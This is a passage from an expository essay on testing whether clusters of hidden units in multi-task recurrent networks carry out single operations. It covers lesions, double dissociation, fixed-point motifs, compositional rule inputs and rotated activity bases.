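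*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes another option, using the constant that keeps the model's performance as high as possible. Any remaining damage can't be due to a poor choice of constant, so it is a conservative estimate of how much the model depends on the varying signal.

#### States the network never met in training

A lesion can also push a network into patterns of activity it never encountered in training. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) makes this point about zeroing parts of networks that were trained without randomly skipping layers. In recurrent networks, the altered activity also feeds back at every step. A two-second trial has 100 steps of 20 milliseconds, and over those steps a small disturbance at the start can grow until the remaining units' behavior has little to do with the missing cluster's role.

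If a cluster normally inhibits the others, silencing it may let their activity rise far above the usual range. Every task might then fail, and the cluster would look general-purpose even if its only role was inhibition. Comparing the remaining units' activity with their range in the intact network would reveal this. Silencing the cluster for only part of a trial, such as the memory period, also leaves less time for the disturbance to spread.

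### Roles that a single lesion hides

Lesions can miss a cluster's role as well as exaggerate it. If two clusters store the same direction, removing either one alone may have no effect, and only removing both would show that the network needs at least one of them. With 12 clusters, testing all 66 pairs is easy, but there are 4,096 possible combinations in total.

Other parts of a network may also change their behavior after a lesion. The Hydra Effect describes this self-repair in language models, where later layers can compensate for the loss of an earlier one immediately, without retraining. A small drop in performance therefore shows that the network can perform the task almost as well without the component, but not that the component did nothing in the intact network.

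Partial lesions can help show whether a network uses a cluster. One could remove a tenth of the cluster's units, then two tenths, and so on, measuring the average error in degrees each time. A steady rise in error would suggest that the network uses the cluster, even if accuracy doesn't change until most of the units are gone.

### Lesions in large language models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks from four domains (language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning). For each task, they estimated how much each neuron supported the right answer and kept the top 0.1%. The average overlap between these sets was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains, and grouping the tasks by overlap largely recovered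 the four domains. Then, while a model performed one task, they replaced the activity of another task's top neurons with those neurons' activity on a matched problem with a different answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were from the same domain and 2.5 points when they were not. For social reasoning, the drops were only 7.9 and 2.0 points, and the difference was not statistically significant. Replacing more neurons caused larger drops but was less selective. In one model, going from the top 0.05% to the top 5% raised the drop within domains from 15.0 to 43.0 points and the drop in other domains from 1.2 to 16.6. Setting the neurons to zero or to their mean activity gave the same overall pattern in that model, but with smaller drops. For formal reasoning, the drop within the domain was 32.9 points with matched replacement, 8.0 with the mean and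 6.2 with zero. This is good evidence that related tasks depend on some of the same neurons. However, the study grouped tasks rather than neurons, so it doesn't show whether the neurons form separate clusters.

### Double dissociation

Suppose removing cluster X impairs Anti and spares DM 1. This single dissociation could occur simply because Anti is harder. If both tasks depend on the same resource and Anti needs more of it, moderate damage anywhere could impair Anti first.

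Neuropsychologists therefore look for a second lesion with the opposite effect. With invented accuracies, a double dissociation looks like this:

| | Anti | DM 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove cluster X | 20% | 94% |
| Remove cluster Y | 95% | 55% |

Difficulty alone can't explain this table. Suppose each lesion leaves some amount of a single shared resource, and performance on both tasks rises with that amount. Anti is worse without X than without Y, so removing X must leave less of the resource. DM 1 should then be no better without X than without Y, but in the table it is much better. The tasks must therefore depend on at least two things that the lesions affect differently.

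Those two things need not be modules. Tim Shallice discussed several alternatives in *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988), including a continuum of processing resources. Suppose 100 units differ smoothly in how much they contribute to two tasks. Unit 1 contributes 1 to task A and 99 to task B, unit 2 contributes 2 and 98, and so on up to unit 100, which contributes 100 and 0. There is no gap anywhere in the series. The effects of removing 30 units from either end are:

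| Lesion | Loss of support for A | Loss of support for B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove units 71 to 100 | 51% | 9% |
| Remove units 1 to 30 | 9% | 51% |

If each task can tolerate losing 20% of its support but not 50%, the result is a perfect double dissociation with no separate groups. This matters for hidden units because k-means would readily divide such a series into clusters, and lesioning the clusters at the ends would then seem to confirm them. The lesions would correctly show which units matter for which task, but not whether the units form distinct groups.

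Removing units one at a time, starting with those that have the strongest preference for task A, can distinguish two separate groups from a continuous series. If there are two groups, task B should be unaffected until all of A's group is gone. In the continuous series, B has already lost 9% of its support after 30 units are removed and 25% after 50.

#### Plaut's reading network

David Plaut made the objection with a trained network in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995). The network read words by converting their letters into meanings and their meanings into sounds. Some words were concrete and others abstract, and the concrete words had more features of meaning. The design did not assign the two kinds of word to separate parts of the network.

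Damage to the connections leading from letters to meaning impaired abstract words more than concrete ones. Severe damage to a set of "clean-up" units, which pull an imprecise meaning toward the nearest familiar one, impaired concrete words more. Concrete words relied more on clean-up because they had more features that those units could use. Someone who saw only the errors might have concluded that the network had a module for each kind of word.

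Plaut also repeated lesions of the same size in the same place, choosing the connections at random each time. The effects varied widely, so a researcher who picked two extreme cases could find a dissociation that the average lesion didn't show. This is a serious problem for studies of single patients, whose brain damage nobody can repeat.

#### Replies to the objection

One reply is that Plaut's lesions did reveal a division of labor. The direct connections and the clean-up units do different things, and the double dissociation correctly indicated that they were not interchangeable, but it would be a mistake to name them after the tasks that failed. On this view, a double dissociation is evidence that two clusters have different roles, but it doesn't show what those roles are. This seems right to me for the 2019 lesions too, where the Anti cluster is named for the tasks it serves rather than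 for what it computes.

Small networks may also exaggerate the problem. In *Connectionist Modelling* (1995), John Bullinaria and Nick Chater found that some double dissociations in small networks disappeared in larger ones. With more units, damage consistently impaired irregular items before regular ones, which is only a single dissociation. In a small network, a few units can matter a lot for particular items, so the outcome depends on which units the lesion damages.

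Researchers can address Plaut's point about extreme cases in simulated networks by running thousands of lesions and reporting all of them. If removing the Anti cluster impairs Anti and spares DM 1, while removing random groups of the same size almost never does, chance is an unlikely explanation. Ruling out a continuum would still require the ordered removal described above or a test for separate groups in the profiles.

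### Lesions of a microprocessor

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried lesions on a system that people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers, and removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time. After each lesion, they tested whether the chip could still start the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

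Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 each affected only one or two games. Some transistors were necessary only for Donkey Kong and others only for Space Invaders, which meets the definition of a double dissociation. Even so, the chip has no circuit dedicated to Donkey Kong, because its transistors implement simple functions such as adding binary digits, and the games differ in which of these functions they use.

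The chip does have modules, including registers that store numbers and a unit that does arithmetic. The lesions did not reveal them because each game uses a huge number of operations, and no two games differ in just one. Programs that only add numbers or only move them between registers would have been better tests of what the modules do.

The chip is also an imperfect comparison for hidden units, because engineers gave most of its parts exact jobs, while a trained network often spreads a job over many units. Removing a cluster is more like removing a register than a single transistor. Still, the COG tasks, with up to 11 operators each, have much the same weakness as the video games.

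The 20 cognitive tasks are better suited to lesion experiments because many of them come in closely matched pairs. If removing a cluster impairs Dly Go and Dly Anti but spares Go and Anti, a natural explanation is that the cluster supports memory. But the delayed tasks also present the stimulus only briefly, so the cluster might instead help the network register short stimuli. Testing the lesioned network with a brief stimulus and no delay, and then with a long stimulus followed by a delay, would distinguish between these explanations.

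## Testing whether each cluster carries out one operation

The claim that each cluster carries out one operation is usually inferred from which tasks involve the cluster. For example, if the activity of a cluster's hidden units varies only in Dly Go, Dly Anti and the delayed decision tasks, which all require memory, one might infer that the cluster stores the remembered direction. Lesions support this inference by showing that the network's performance on those tasks depends on the cluster, but they don't show what the cluster contributes.

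The tasks in which a cluster is active may not identify the operation it carries out. A cluster that stores directions should be active in every task that requires storage, but so should a cluster that turns a stored direction into a response, or one that does both. The list of tasks is stronger evidence for one operation when fewer other operations would produce the same list.

### Clusters and operators in COG

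COG seems ideal for testing the claim, because its designers built every task from eight known operators. In the COG paper, Yang and colleagues present a map in which the controller's units fall into groups with similar profiles, but they neither match the groups to the operators nor report silencing any group. For their ablations, they removed whole parts of the architecture, such as spatial attention, and trained each reduced network from the start. This tests which parts a network needs to learn the tasks, but provides little evidence about what the clusters in a trained controller do.

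The missing comparison would take little work, because each task's graph shows which operators the task uses. If a cluster supports Equal, its profile should be high in the tasks that contain Equal and low in the rest.

However, the design of the operators would limit the result. The other operators work on the objects that Select finds, so nearly every task must include Select, and a cluster for it would have an almost flat profile. The And and Switch operators both need truth values, which only Exist and Equal can produce from objects and their attributes, so neither occurs without at least one of those two. Equal needs a color or shape to compare, which normally comes from GetColor or GetShape. The task language therefore requires many operators to appear together, regardless of what the network does.

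Some operations may also happen outside the controller. The COG network has a visual system and a separate short-term memory for locations, and the controller sends signals that direct both. When an instruction specifies a red object, the controller might only send a signal for red, while the visual layers select the object. In one example the team examined, the network kept object locations in the separate memory even when pointing did not immediately require them. A controller cluster that is active in memory tasks might therefore direct the memory without holding its contents.

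Another difficulty is that the controller runs for several steps on each image, and the COG profiles average over those steps. The same units could help select an object at the second step and compare its color at the fourth, and the average would combine both roles into one number.

### Operations that the profiles cannot tell apart

The 20 cognitive tasks have the same problem in a simpler form. Here 1 means that a task uses an operation:

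| Task | Produce a response | Store the direction | Recall the direction | Reverse the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dly Go | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Anti | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dly Anti | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each column shows the profile expected of a cluster that carries out only that operation. The columns for storing and recalling are identical because storing a direction is useful only if the network later recalls it. A cluster with this profile could therefore do either or both.

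The column for producing a response has a 1 for every task. A cluster that encodes the stimulus in every task would have the same profile, and so would a cluster that carries out two operations in different tasks. For example, a unit might drive ordinary responses in Go and Dly Go (1, 1, 0, 0) and reversed responses in Anti and Dly Anti (0, 0, 1, 1), which add up to (1, 1, 1, 1).

Two clusters can also carry out the same operation. If the rule inputs activate one group of units to reverse the direction in Anti and another in Dly Anti, neither group will have the profile in the last column, and each will look specific to one task. Groups 1 and 2 in the 2019 network are a similar case. Both amplify the relevant evidence, each for a different modality, so they could count as two operations or as two copies of one.

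Some operations may have no cluster. In the economic networks of Battista and colleagues, the value of a risky offer depends on its quantity multiplied by its probability. With the recurrent connections removed, the hidden units' activity still fitted this product significantly better than the sum of quantity and probability. The network approximates the multiplication through its input weights and activation function, before the units interact. A search for a multiplication cluster would probably find units involved in every task with probabilities, and most of those units have other functions.

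#### How many tasks are enough

Suppose the operations contribute independently to a unit's activity, and each contributes the same variance in every task that uses it. The unit's profile is then

$$\mathrm{TV}_i(A) = \sum_k B_{Ak}\,v_{ik}$$

Here *B<sub>Ak</sub>* is the entry for task *A* and operation *k* in a table like the one above, and *v<sub>ik</sub>* is the variance that operation *k* causes in unit *i*. The one-operation claim is that each unit's *v* is nonzero for exactly one operation, and that this operation is the same for all the units in a cluster.

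If each cluster carries out one operation, a few tasks are enough to tell the operations apart. Four tasks allow 14 different columns of zeros and ones, excluding the two whose entries are all the same. Testing whether each cluster does carry out one operation is harder, because the alternative is a unit with several nonzero values of *v*. Recovering those values requires that no column be a weighted sum of the others, which takes at least as many tasks as operations. COG has 44 tasks and at most eleven operators, so it has enough tasks, and dependencies among the operators are the more likely obstacle.

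#### A better set of tasks

An experimenter can avoid many of these problems before training:

1. List the operations and fill in the table.
2. Look for columns that are identical, flat or a weighted sum of others, and add tasks that break the pattern.
3. Use the same stimuli and timing wherever possible, so that a change in operation doesn't also change the input.
4. Include each operation in several contexts, to see whether the same units carry it out in all of them.
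5. Leave out some combinations of operations for later tests.

Storage and recall are hard to separate because recall requires storage. One solution is a task with two kinds of trial. Both begin with a stimulus direction, followed by a delay. In half of the trials, the network must then respond in the stored direction. In the other half, a new stimulus appears and the network must respond to that instead. Nothing during the delay indicates which kind of trial it is, so the network has to store the direction in both, but only the first kind requires recall. Computing the task variance separately for the two kinds of trial would give storage and recall different columns.

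### Fixed points and ring attractors

The best evidence for the claim comes from Driscoll and colleagues, who tried to identify the operations in the network's dynamics instead of inferring them from a list of tasks. Their method relies on fixed points, which are patterns of activity that stay the same from one step to the next as long as the inputs are constant. With the noise off, the update equation gives

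$$\mathbf{r}^* = f\left(W_{\text{rec}}\,\mathbf{r}^* + W_{\text{in}}\,\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{b}\right)$$

A single ReLU unit shows how fixed points can serve different purposes. Suppose the unit connects to itself with weight *w*, and α is 0.2.

- If *w* is 0.5 and the input is 1, the fixed point is at 2. An activity of 1 moves to 1.1 on the next step, so the distance to the fixed point shrinks by 10%. The unit always ends at 2, wherever it starts.
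- If *w* is 1 and the input is 0, every positive activity is a fixed point. The unit keeps whatever value it has, which makes it a memory.
- If *w* is 1.5 and the input is 0, activity grows by 10% per step. The fixed point at 0 is unstable, so small differences become large ones. This is useful for making decisions.

In a network with many units, a fixed point can be stable in some directions of activity and unstable in others. A ring attractor is a closed loop of fixed points. Activity near the loop moves onto it, but nothing pushes it along the loop, so its position can store a direction between 0 and 360 degrees. Driscoll and colleagues call the dynamics around a set of fixed points a dynamical motif when those dynamics carry out one computation.

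The method suits these tasks because the inputs stay constant within each task period. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* includes the same 15 tasks among its test problems for this reason. When an input changes, the network has a new set of fixed points, which one can compare with the previous set.

#### Memory and response in Dly Go

Driscoll and colleagues use different names for the tasks. Dly Go, for instance, is MemoryPro in their paper. In a network trained only on this task, they found the following sequence:

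1. Before the stimulus, activity settles at a fixed point in the center of a ring.
2. The stimulus moves activity away from the center, toward a fixed point that depends on the stimulus direction.
3. When the stimulus disappears, activity moves onto the ring and stays at the position for that direction.
4. When the fixation input drops to zero, the ring rotates into directions of activity that affect the output, and the network responds.

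The rotation explains how the network can store a direction without responding to it. Each output is a weighted sum of the hidden activities, so some changes in activity leave the output unchanged. For example, a memory unit might have an output weight of 0 and a response unit an output weight of 1. During the delay their activities are 0.8 and 0, so the output is 0. If the response unit's activity rises to 0.8 when the fixation input ends, the output becomes 0.8. Driscoll and colleagues call the directions of activity change that leave the output unchanged output-null, and those that change it output-potent.

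To test whether the memory ring and the response ring were the same structure, they mixed the inputs of the two periods in steps of 5% and found the fixed points at every step. The fixed points formed an approximate ring at each step, and this ring moved smoothly from the memory position to the response position. They concluded that the network uses a single ring for both periods.

They then trained a network on Dly Go and Dly Anti together. The stimulus drove activity toward a different fixed point in each task, but the network then stored the response direction on the same ring in both. Networks almost ten times as large, trained without noise, still shared fixed points between the tasks, so a shortage of units is unlikely to explain the sharing.

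### Blocks of units and task periods

Driscoll and colleagues trained a network on all 15 tasks. The sorted table of each unit's variance in each task period has blocks in which one group of units varies strongly during one group of periods. The periods in a block tend to require the same computation, even when they come from different tasks.

Analyzing each task period separately distinguishes the two columns that were identical in the earlier table. Clusters a and b vary while the network stores a direction, and cluster c varies when the network uses that direction to respond. Other clusters vary during stimuli, some of them specific to one modality or to reversed responses.

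Responses occupy at least two blocks. One contains delayed responses, for which the network already has all the information it needs, and the other contains reaction-time responses, for which it has to process a new stimulus and respond at once. An experimenter who listed "produce a response" as one operation would conclude that it was split across clusters. Driscoll and colleagues treat the two kinds of response as different computations, which is reasonable, since only the delayed response can use a direction prepared in advance.

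Working memory, which a psychologist would list as one operation, also divides into at least three motifs in these networks. The network stores a direction in a ring. For the two category tasks, it needs only the category of the first stimulus, which it stores in two separate stable points. In the context-dependent decision tasks, it also has to remember how strong a stimulus was, and it uses a plane of fixed points.

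The matching task DMS, its opposite DNMS, and RT Anti each had a period with its own block and little in common with any other period. The network apparently solves these parts of the tasks with motifs it doesn't reuse.

### Six lesions

To connect the clusters to the motifs, Driscoll and colleagues silenced units, reran the tasks and searched for the fixed points again. They compared periods that should need the lost motif with periods that should not:

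| Clusters removed | Motif | Periods with little change | Periods that changed markedly |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | Delayed response | Stimulus in Dly Go and Dly Anti | Response in Dly Go and Dly Anti |
| f | Reversed stimulus | Stimulus and response in Dly Go | Stimulus and response in Dly Anti |
| g | Modality 1 | Stimulus and response in Dly DM 2 | Stimulus and response in Dly DM 1 |
| k | Modality 2 | Stimulus and response in Dly DM 1 | Stimulus and response in Dly DM 2 |
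| t and u | Category memory | Memory and response in Dly DM 1 | Memory and response in DMC |
| a and b | Direction memory | Memory and response in DMC | Memory and response in Dly DM 1 |

The last two rows show a double dissociation within memory. Both DMC and Dly DM 1 have a delay, so removing a cluster that only sustained activity during delays should affect both tasks. Instead, removing one pair of clusters disrupted the stored category, and removing the other pair disrupted the stored direction.

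#### The delayed-response cluster

Cluster c is the most convincing example of a cluster that carries out one operation. Its units' activity varies mainly during the response periods of tasks with a delayed response, and removing the cluster impaired only those tasks.

In the intact network, the stimulus in Dly Go moved activity toward a stable fixed point. After the lesion, that fixed point was in almost the same place, and activity still moved toward it. The same was true of Dly Anti. The network could therefore still take in the stimulus and distinguish Dly Anti from Dly Go.

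The damage appeared when the fixation input dropped to zero. At that point the ring normally rotates into the output-potent directions. Without cluster c it hardly rotated, so the activity had little effect on the output and the network failed the task.

This result suggests that cluster c carries out something close to a single operation, turning a stored direction into a response when the fixation input ends. If the cluster encoded the stimulus, removing it should have changed the stimulus period, but it didn't. A general motor cluster would also have been necessary for reaction-time responses, which the lesion spared. The lesion affected Dly Go and Dly Anti alike, so the cluster isn't specific to the ordinary or the reversed response.

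At the level of single units, this operation might be simpler than a rotation. In the example with two units, removing the response unit leaves the memory unit at 0.8 and the output at 0. A researcher looking at single units would describe this as the loss of a relay between memory and output, while one looking at the population would say that activity no longer rotated into an output-potent direction. Both descriptions fit the result, so the lesion supports the claim that the cluster carries out an operation at this level, but it doesn't show that the cluster computes anything more complicated than a gated copy.

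### Limits of the evidence from motifs

The method itself produces part of the contrast between periods. Driscoll and colleagues chose clusters by the periods in which they vary, and their penalty on activity discourages units from being active in other periods. If a cluster is almost silent during the stimulus, setting it to zero can't change much then, so the lack of damage in such periods is weaker evidence than it looks. The damage in the affected periods is more informative, because the variance alone did not imply that the ring would remain but fail to rotate.

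Clusters and motifs also don't match one to one, as the merged pairs of clusters show. If t and u do the same thing, one operation has two clusters. If they do different things that category memory requires, the operation has parts that the analysis doesn't describe. Removing t and u separately and comparing the errors would help distinguish these cases.

The arbitrary choice of where to cut the tree matters for the same reason. If researchers name the operations after choosing the cut, each cluster could seem to carry out one operation whether the clusters are broad or narrow. Researchers can test the claim only if they list the operations before choosing the cut.

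#### What interpolation can establish

Driscoll and colleagues tested whether two tasks share a motif by mixing the tasks' rule inputs in small steps and following the fixed point closest to the network's activity. If the fixed point moved smoothly and kept the same stability, they considered the motif shared. The two category tasks passed this test in the stimulus period. For Anti and RT Go, the fixed point jumped to a distant location and its stability changed partway, so they classified the motifs as different.

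However, the test follows only the straight line between two rule inputs. A jump along that line doesn't rule out a smooth change along another path, and nobody can check every path. The test can therefore support the claim that two tasks share a motif, but it cannot prove that two motifs are distinct. Showing that a cluster carries out one operation requires evidence of both, since the cluster must be shared by some tasks and separate from the others.

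The procedure also requires judgment. A network can have hundreds of fixed points at once, and the researchers had to decide which one was relevant. For the category tasks, they followed the nearest unstable fixed point instead of the nearest one overall. Their threshold for accepting approximate fixed points varied by twelve orders of magnitude across cases.

Tasks also shared motifs to varying degrees. Driscoll and colleagues compared pairs of tasks by how close the network's activity was before the stimulus and how similarly it changed afterward. They found no gap between the pairs that shared a motif and those that did not.

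Few studies attempt this kind of analysis, partly because it is laborious. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (2026) notes that researchers have had to tailor it to each task and each input period. The paper proposes a faster measure of how the dynamics change as the fixation input varies, but says that establishing reuse from that measure alone would still take more work on every task.

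#### Similar activity with different effects

*Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator* (Hazelden, 2026) tested how well several measures recover the known motifs in a 256-unit network that performed the same 15 tasks. Hazelden used each measure to compute the similarity between periods of different tasks. A measure's score is the probability that a random pair of periods with the same motif is more similar than a random pair with different motifs, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

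Task variance by period scored 0.941, better than the correlations in hidden activity (0.852) and slightly better than Hazelden's own measure (0.920 with the same number of trials). This supports using variance profiles to guess which periods share a motif.

Much of that success may come from the type of period. Memory periods, for example, resemble each other partly because they all have the same kind of input. When Hazelden shuffled the motif labels but preserved the period types, the new measure's score fell only to 0.812. By this estimate, the type of period accounts for about three quarters of the improvement over chance. The real score was still clearly higher than the shuffled ones (*p* = 0.0002). The paper gives no such comparison for task variance, so it is unclear how much of that measure's score of 0.941 comes from the type of period alone.

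Hazelden's measure tracks how a small disturbance at one moment affects activity later. A simple example shows why this can differ from activity itself. Take two units with

$$x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t + c\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = 0.8\,y_t$$

If *x* starts at 1 and *y* at 0, then *y* stays at 0 and *x* declines in the same way whatever the value of *c*. Networks with *c* = 0 and *c* = 0.5 therefore have identical activity and identical variance profiles. But raising *y* by 0.1 changes the next *x* only in the network with *c* = 0.5, by 0.05. The profiles cannot show that only this network has a working connection from *y* to *x*.

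The category tasks may be a real case of this kind. In the network of Driscoll and colleagues, the two tasks share their memory of the first category but require opposite decisions about the second stimulus. Hazelden found that disturbances could grow or shrink by nearly the same amounts in the two tasks while moving activity in substantially different directions. A cluster could store the same category in both tasks and still affect the rest of the network differently.

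### Adding and subtracting rule inputs

If tasks consist of reusable operations, a network should be able to combine them in new ways when instructed to. The 2019 version applied this idea using composite rule inputs, and the input Anti + Dly Go − Go made the network perform Dly Anti.

The arithmetic applies to the input weights. Each rule unit has one weight onto each hidden unit, and the hidden unit sums its inputs. If a hidden unit's weights from the Anti, Dly Go and Go rule units are −0.4, 0.6 and 0.1, the composite input is −0.4 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.1. If the weight from the Dly Anti rule unit is also close to 0.1, and the same holds across the layer, the network receives almost the same instruction as it would from the Dly Anti rule unit. The 2019 team found this kind of structure in the rule weights.

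Neither Anti alone nor Anti + Dly Go produced Dly Anti, so it wasn't enough for the input to contain the right components. A second composite, Ctx Dly DM 2 + Ctx DM 1 − Ctx DM 2, worked better than the alternatives for Ctx Dly DM 1. These results held across 40 networks.

A successful composite input shows that the difference between two tasks transfers to another task. Lesions cannot show this, because they only show that tasks depend on the same units. For example, adding the Dly Go input and subtracting the Go input changes Anti in the same way that it changes Go.

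This evidence is limited, however, because the network had already learned Dly Anti with that task's own rule input, so the composite was a new way to request a familiar task. A stricter test would leave Dly Anti out of training. The COG networks passed a test of this kind when they performed tasks they had never trained on, but the team did not examine which clusters those networks used.

The other gap is that the composite input is defined without reference to clusters, so the same arithmetic can work in a network whose units all mix memory with reversal. One could connect the composite to the clusters by giving the network the composite input and then silencing the delayed-response cluster. If the composite triggers the usual operation, the ring should again fail to rotate.

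#### The failure on matching tasks

The composite that failed to produce DMS, DMC + DNMS − DNMC, seems just as natural, since DNMS − DNMC should replace comparing categories with comparing directions. The motifs may explain the failure. In the network of Driscoll and colleagues, DMS and DNMS each have a period with its own block of units. If the two tasks don't share the step that compares directions, subtracting DNMC from DNMS isolates something that only DNMS uses, and adding it to DMC won't help produce DMS. This explanation combines results from different networks, so it needs a direct test, such as training many networks on the same tasks and checking whether the composite succeeds more often when DMS and DNMS share more units.

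The failure also shows that inferring operations from task names is risky. A network trained by gradient descent does not have to split DMS and DNMS into the same comparison followed by opposite responses, even though a person would describe them that way.

### Reusing operations in a new task

Driscoll and colleagues ran a stricter test of reuse. They trained networks on other tasks, froze all the weights, and then taught each network Dly Anti by adjusting only the weights from a new rule input. A network of 256 units has 256 such weights. Because the recurrent connections were frozen, the network could learn the task only by using dynamics that those connections already allowed.

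| Tasks learned first | Relevant motifs | Learning Dly Anti |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 others | Reversal and memory | Fast |
| Anti and Dly Go | Reversal and memory | About as fast and as well |
| Go and Dly Go | Memory only | Slow and variable |
| None | None | Much slower, or failed |

Two earlier tasks were enough if they supplied both parts. In those networks, activity during the stimulus closely resembled that in Anti, and activity during memory resembled that in Dly Go. Interpolation also connected the fixed points. This is strong evidence that the new task combined two existing motifs.

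The networks that started with Go and Dly Go sometimes learned Dly Anti too, although they had never learned to reverse a direction. Their rule inputs created a new motif for the stimulus while reusing the old one for memory. Learning through the rule input alone is therefore not enough to show reuse, and one also has to compare the speed of learning and the dynamics.

In a similar experiment, the 2019 team first trained networks on context-dependent decision tasks and then taught them Dly Anti through the rule input. The networks learned it slowly. A preliminary analysis indicated that they used units whose preferred stimulus and response directions already differed. They therefore appear to reverse a direction in a different way, using units that had developed for other purposes.

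Tasks with unusual motifs gained less from the method. Networks learned DMS and DNMS less well through a new rule input than by training all their weights on that task alone. This is consistent with these tasks having separate blocks, and it makes the composite's failure less surprising.

Shi and colleagues reused sets of weights. One of their five arithmetic rules was the composite *a*(*a* + *b*), which they reproduced without retraining by connecting the extracted subnetworks along alternative pathways. The task set suits this test well because the composite has a known relation to the simpler rules. But the networks had already trained on the composite, so here too the recombined parts only reproduced, in a new way, a result the networks had already learned.

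Another approach is to build separate modules from the start. *Compositional meta-learning through probabilistic task inference* (2025) describes a model in which each module implements one reusable computation and a gating network learns how tasks combine them. Such a model can show that single-operation modules help with learning new tasks, but it provides no evidence that each cluster in an ordinary network carries out a single operation.

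### Evidence for a one-operation claim

To show that a cluster carries out a particular operation, a researcher has to specify the operation and its inputs and outputs in advance. Four kinds of evidence can then support or contradict the claim.

#### Selectivity by period

If a cluster carries out one operation, it should vary in the periods that require that operation and not in otherwise similar periods. For example, a cluster that stores directions should vary in delays where the network needs a direction, and much less in delays where it needs only a category. Comparing delays with stimulus periods is too easy a test, as Hazelden's shuffled labels show.

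#### Decoding the inputs and outputs

A decoder is a simple model that predicts a variable, such as stimulus direction, from the activity of units. If a cluster compares two stimuli, a decoder should be able to predict the strength of each stimulus from the units that feed the cluster, and to predict which stimulus is stronger from the cluster itself.

Reversal is harder to test because the stimulus and response directions determine each other. In Anti, a stimulus at 90 degrees requires a response at 270, so a decoder trained on stimulus direction would succeed on both the input and the output of the operation. Training the decoder on response direction in Go and then applying it to Anti avoids this problem. For a stimulus at 90 degrees, it should return 270 if the cluster's output uses the same code for responses as in Go.

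Osako and colleagues used decoders in this way on recordings from mice. The mice heard two tones, separated by a delay, and after a second delay they licked if the tones matched. They had to remember the first tone during the first delay and their choice during the second. In the medial prefrontal cortex, a decoder trained to identify the first tone during the first delay could predict the choice during the second, and a decoder trained on the choice during the second delay could identify the tone during the first. The experimenters had balanced the trials so that the first tone and the choice were uncorrelated.

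Activity shared between tasks can reflect a shared operation or just shared content. If the same activity represents a tone in two tasks, the brain might only be reusing information about the tone. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, found shared patterns for task-relevant information in monkeys that switched between three related tasks. When the same patterns hold first a tone and then a choice, a shared storage operation is a better explanation.

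Osako and colleagues then grouped 515 neurons from the medial prefrontal cortex into four clusters by their responses. One cluster varied mainly during the tones. Another varied mainly during both delays and contributed strongly to both memory decoders. The study gives good evidence for specialized clusters, but the one-operation claim describes the other two less well, since one carried information about both tones and choices and the other may have reflected a bias in behavior.

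#### A predicted error

If the researcher knows what the cluster does, removing it should produce a particular mistake and not merely lower accuracy:

| Operation | Predicted error without the cluster |
|---|---|
| Store a direction | Responses in random directions after a delay, but correct ones while the stimulus is visible |
| Reverse a direction | Responses toward the stimulus in Anti tasks |
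| Compare two strengths | Responses toward one of the two stimuli, chosen at random |
| Release a delayed response | Little or no response, although one can still decode the direction from other units |

The type of error could settle the earlier uncertainty about the Anti units, which both rotate the stimulus direction and suppress the ordinary response. If only these units suppress that response, removing them should make the network respond toward the stimulus, 180 degrees from the correct direction. If other units also suppress it, the network should often fail to respond. Accuracy is zero in both cases, so the usual lesion table can't distinguish them.

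For the mice, this kind of evidence is indirect. Osako and colleagues trained recurrent networks to reproduce the recorded activity, and silencing particular clusters in those networks disrupted either stimulus processing or memory. In the mice, they could only inactivate whole brain areas, which impaired performance in almost every part of the task.

#### Reuse in a new task

If a cluster carries out one operation, it should take part when the network learns a new task that requires that operation, and removing it should cause the same error there. Driscoll and colleagues showed that networks learn Dly Anti quickly from existing motifs and, in a separate network, that cluster c is necessary for delayed responses. The two experiments could easily be combined by training a network on Anti and Dly Go, identifying its delayed-response cluster from those tasks alone, and then teaching it Dly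 Anti through the rule input. Silencing the cluster during Dly Anti should leave the reversed direction intact on the ring but stop the ring from rotating.

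## Looking for modules that are not aligned with single units

A network can keep two computations separate by using different combinations of the same hidden units. Task-variance profiles, clustering and most lesions treat a single unit as the smallest possible part of a module, so sorting units with these methods would not reveal the separation, however complete it is.

### Rotating two units by 45 degrees

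Suppose unit 1 varies only in task A and unit 2 only in task B, each with a variance of 1. Now replace them with two new units:

$$r_1' = \frac{r_1 + r_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad r_2' = \frac{r_2 - r_1}{\sqrt2}$$

This rotates the activity by 45 degrees. In task A, only *r*<sub>1</sub> varies, and each new unit gets half of its variance. The same happens to *r*<sub>2</sub> in task B.

| | Variance in A | Variance in B | FTV(A, B) |
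|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| New unit 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| New unit 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Measured by FTV, the two units have changed from perfect specialists to perfect generalists. The population still carries the same information, because subtracting *r*<sub>2</sub>′ from *r*<sub>1</sub>′ and dividing by √2 gives back *r*<sub>1</sub>.

Lesioning single units gives the same misleading result, because silencing either new unit halves the signal in both tasks. Removing a direction of activity works better. If *r*<sub>1</sub> is 0.8 in task A, the new units are at 0.57 and −0.57, and if *r*<sub>2</sub> is 0.8 in task B, they are both at 0.57. Subtracting the component along the direction (1, −1) sets the activity in task A to zero and leaves the activity in task B unchanged.

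As the 2019 version notes, a compositional network stays compositional after such mixing, although its clusters disappear.

The choice of axes is not completely arbitrary, however. Rotating the weights along with the activity would leave a linear network's outputs unchanged, but would generally change those of a nonlinear network, because the activation function acts on each unit separately. The rotated activity might even include values that a ReLU unit can't have, such as −0.57. The energy argument also gives a reason for non-negative units to line up with tasks.

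### What to expect from a random rotation

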